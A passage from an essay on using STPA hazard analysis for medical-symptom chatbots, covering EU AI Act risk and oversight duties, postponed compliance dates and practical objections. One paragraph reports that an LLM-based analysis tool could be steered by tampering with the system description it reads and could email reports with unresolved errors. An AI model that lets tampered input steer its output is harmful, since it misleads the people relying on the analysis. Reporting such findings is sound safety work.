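The European Union's AI Act already includes parts of this approach. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of such misuse as well as of normal use, so they cannot rely entirely on their instructions to users. Dobbe gives the example of a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. Tesla stressed that drivers must stay engaged while using Autopilot, but the NTSB found that the design let them disengage for long periods.

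Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Awareness is a modest aim, since training and warnings have done little to prevent automation bias. This also depends on someone having the job of overseeing the system. A hospital can appoint such a person, but a patient using a chatbot alone at home has nobody else to oversee it.

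These duties do not apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation, lists risk management, automatic logging and human oversight among the obligations affected. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* states that high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act must comply from 2 December 2027, and those covered by the product laws in Annex I from 2 August 2028. Annex III includes AI used in employment, education and credit decisions, while medical devices come under Annex I, according to the National Law Review.

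A symptom chatbot sold as a medical device would therefore probably have until August 2028 to comply with the high-risk rules. Those rules may not apply to a general chatbot if its provider does not intend it for medical use, no matter how many people ask it about their health.

### Is such an analysis practical?

Critics can object that a company that replaces its model every few months has no time for hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) says that STPA is labour-intensive and that its cost is the main obstacle to wider use. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA took much less time and money than older methods in the comparisons they know of, but STPA is their own method.

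Much of the work also remains useful when the model changes. A new chatbot may ask better questions, but a sudden headache is still dangerous, and patients still won't know that how quickly it came on matters. The operator would have to reassess the chatbot's part in each unsafe action and repeat the tests, but wouldn't have to start again.

Language models could do some of the analysis, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* presents a tool for this. Its developers ran STPA on the tool itself and found, for example, that it could email a report with unresolved errors and that somebody could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of the system. Automating the analysis saves labour but adds another system that someone has to check.

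Another objection is that the analysis could go on forever, because people can behave in endless ways. Leveson and Thomas keep it manageable by starting with broad hazards, usually no more than seven to ten, and adding detail later. More importantly, a requirement can deal with behaviour that nobody predicted. The woman may stay at home because she has children asleep upstairs, fears the bill or remembers her last night in a waiting room. A designer doesn't have to list these reasons if the chatbot asks what she plans to do and responds to her answer.

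The choice of losses still depends on judgement. An analyst who thinks only about users will not look for harm to the patients behind them in the queue, and no later step in the method will correct the omission. Involving bystanders at the start would help but add to the cost.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can verify that the analysis is complete. Designers can test individual requirements, for example by counting how often the chatbot asks about a headache's onset before it suggests painkillers, or by asking trial participants at the end whether they think it is safe to wait. But these tests cover only the hazards that the analysis identified, so a system could pass them all and still have a hazard that the analysis missed.

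Leveson and Thomas report some comparisons in which the organisers did not tell the analysts that the system had already had an accident, and only the analysts using STPA found its cause. Independent researchers could run a similar test on chatbots by giving several teams the plans for a product from a few years ago, having some teams use STPA, and counting how many of the later incidents each team predicted.
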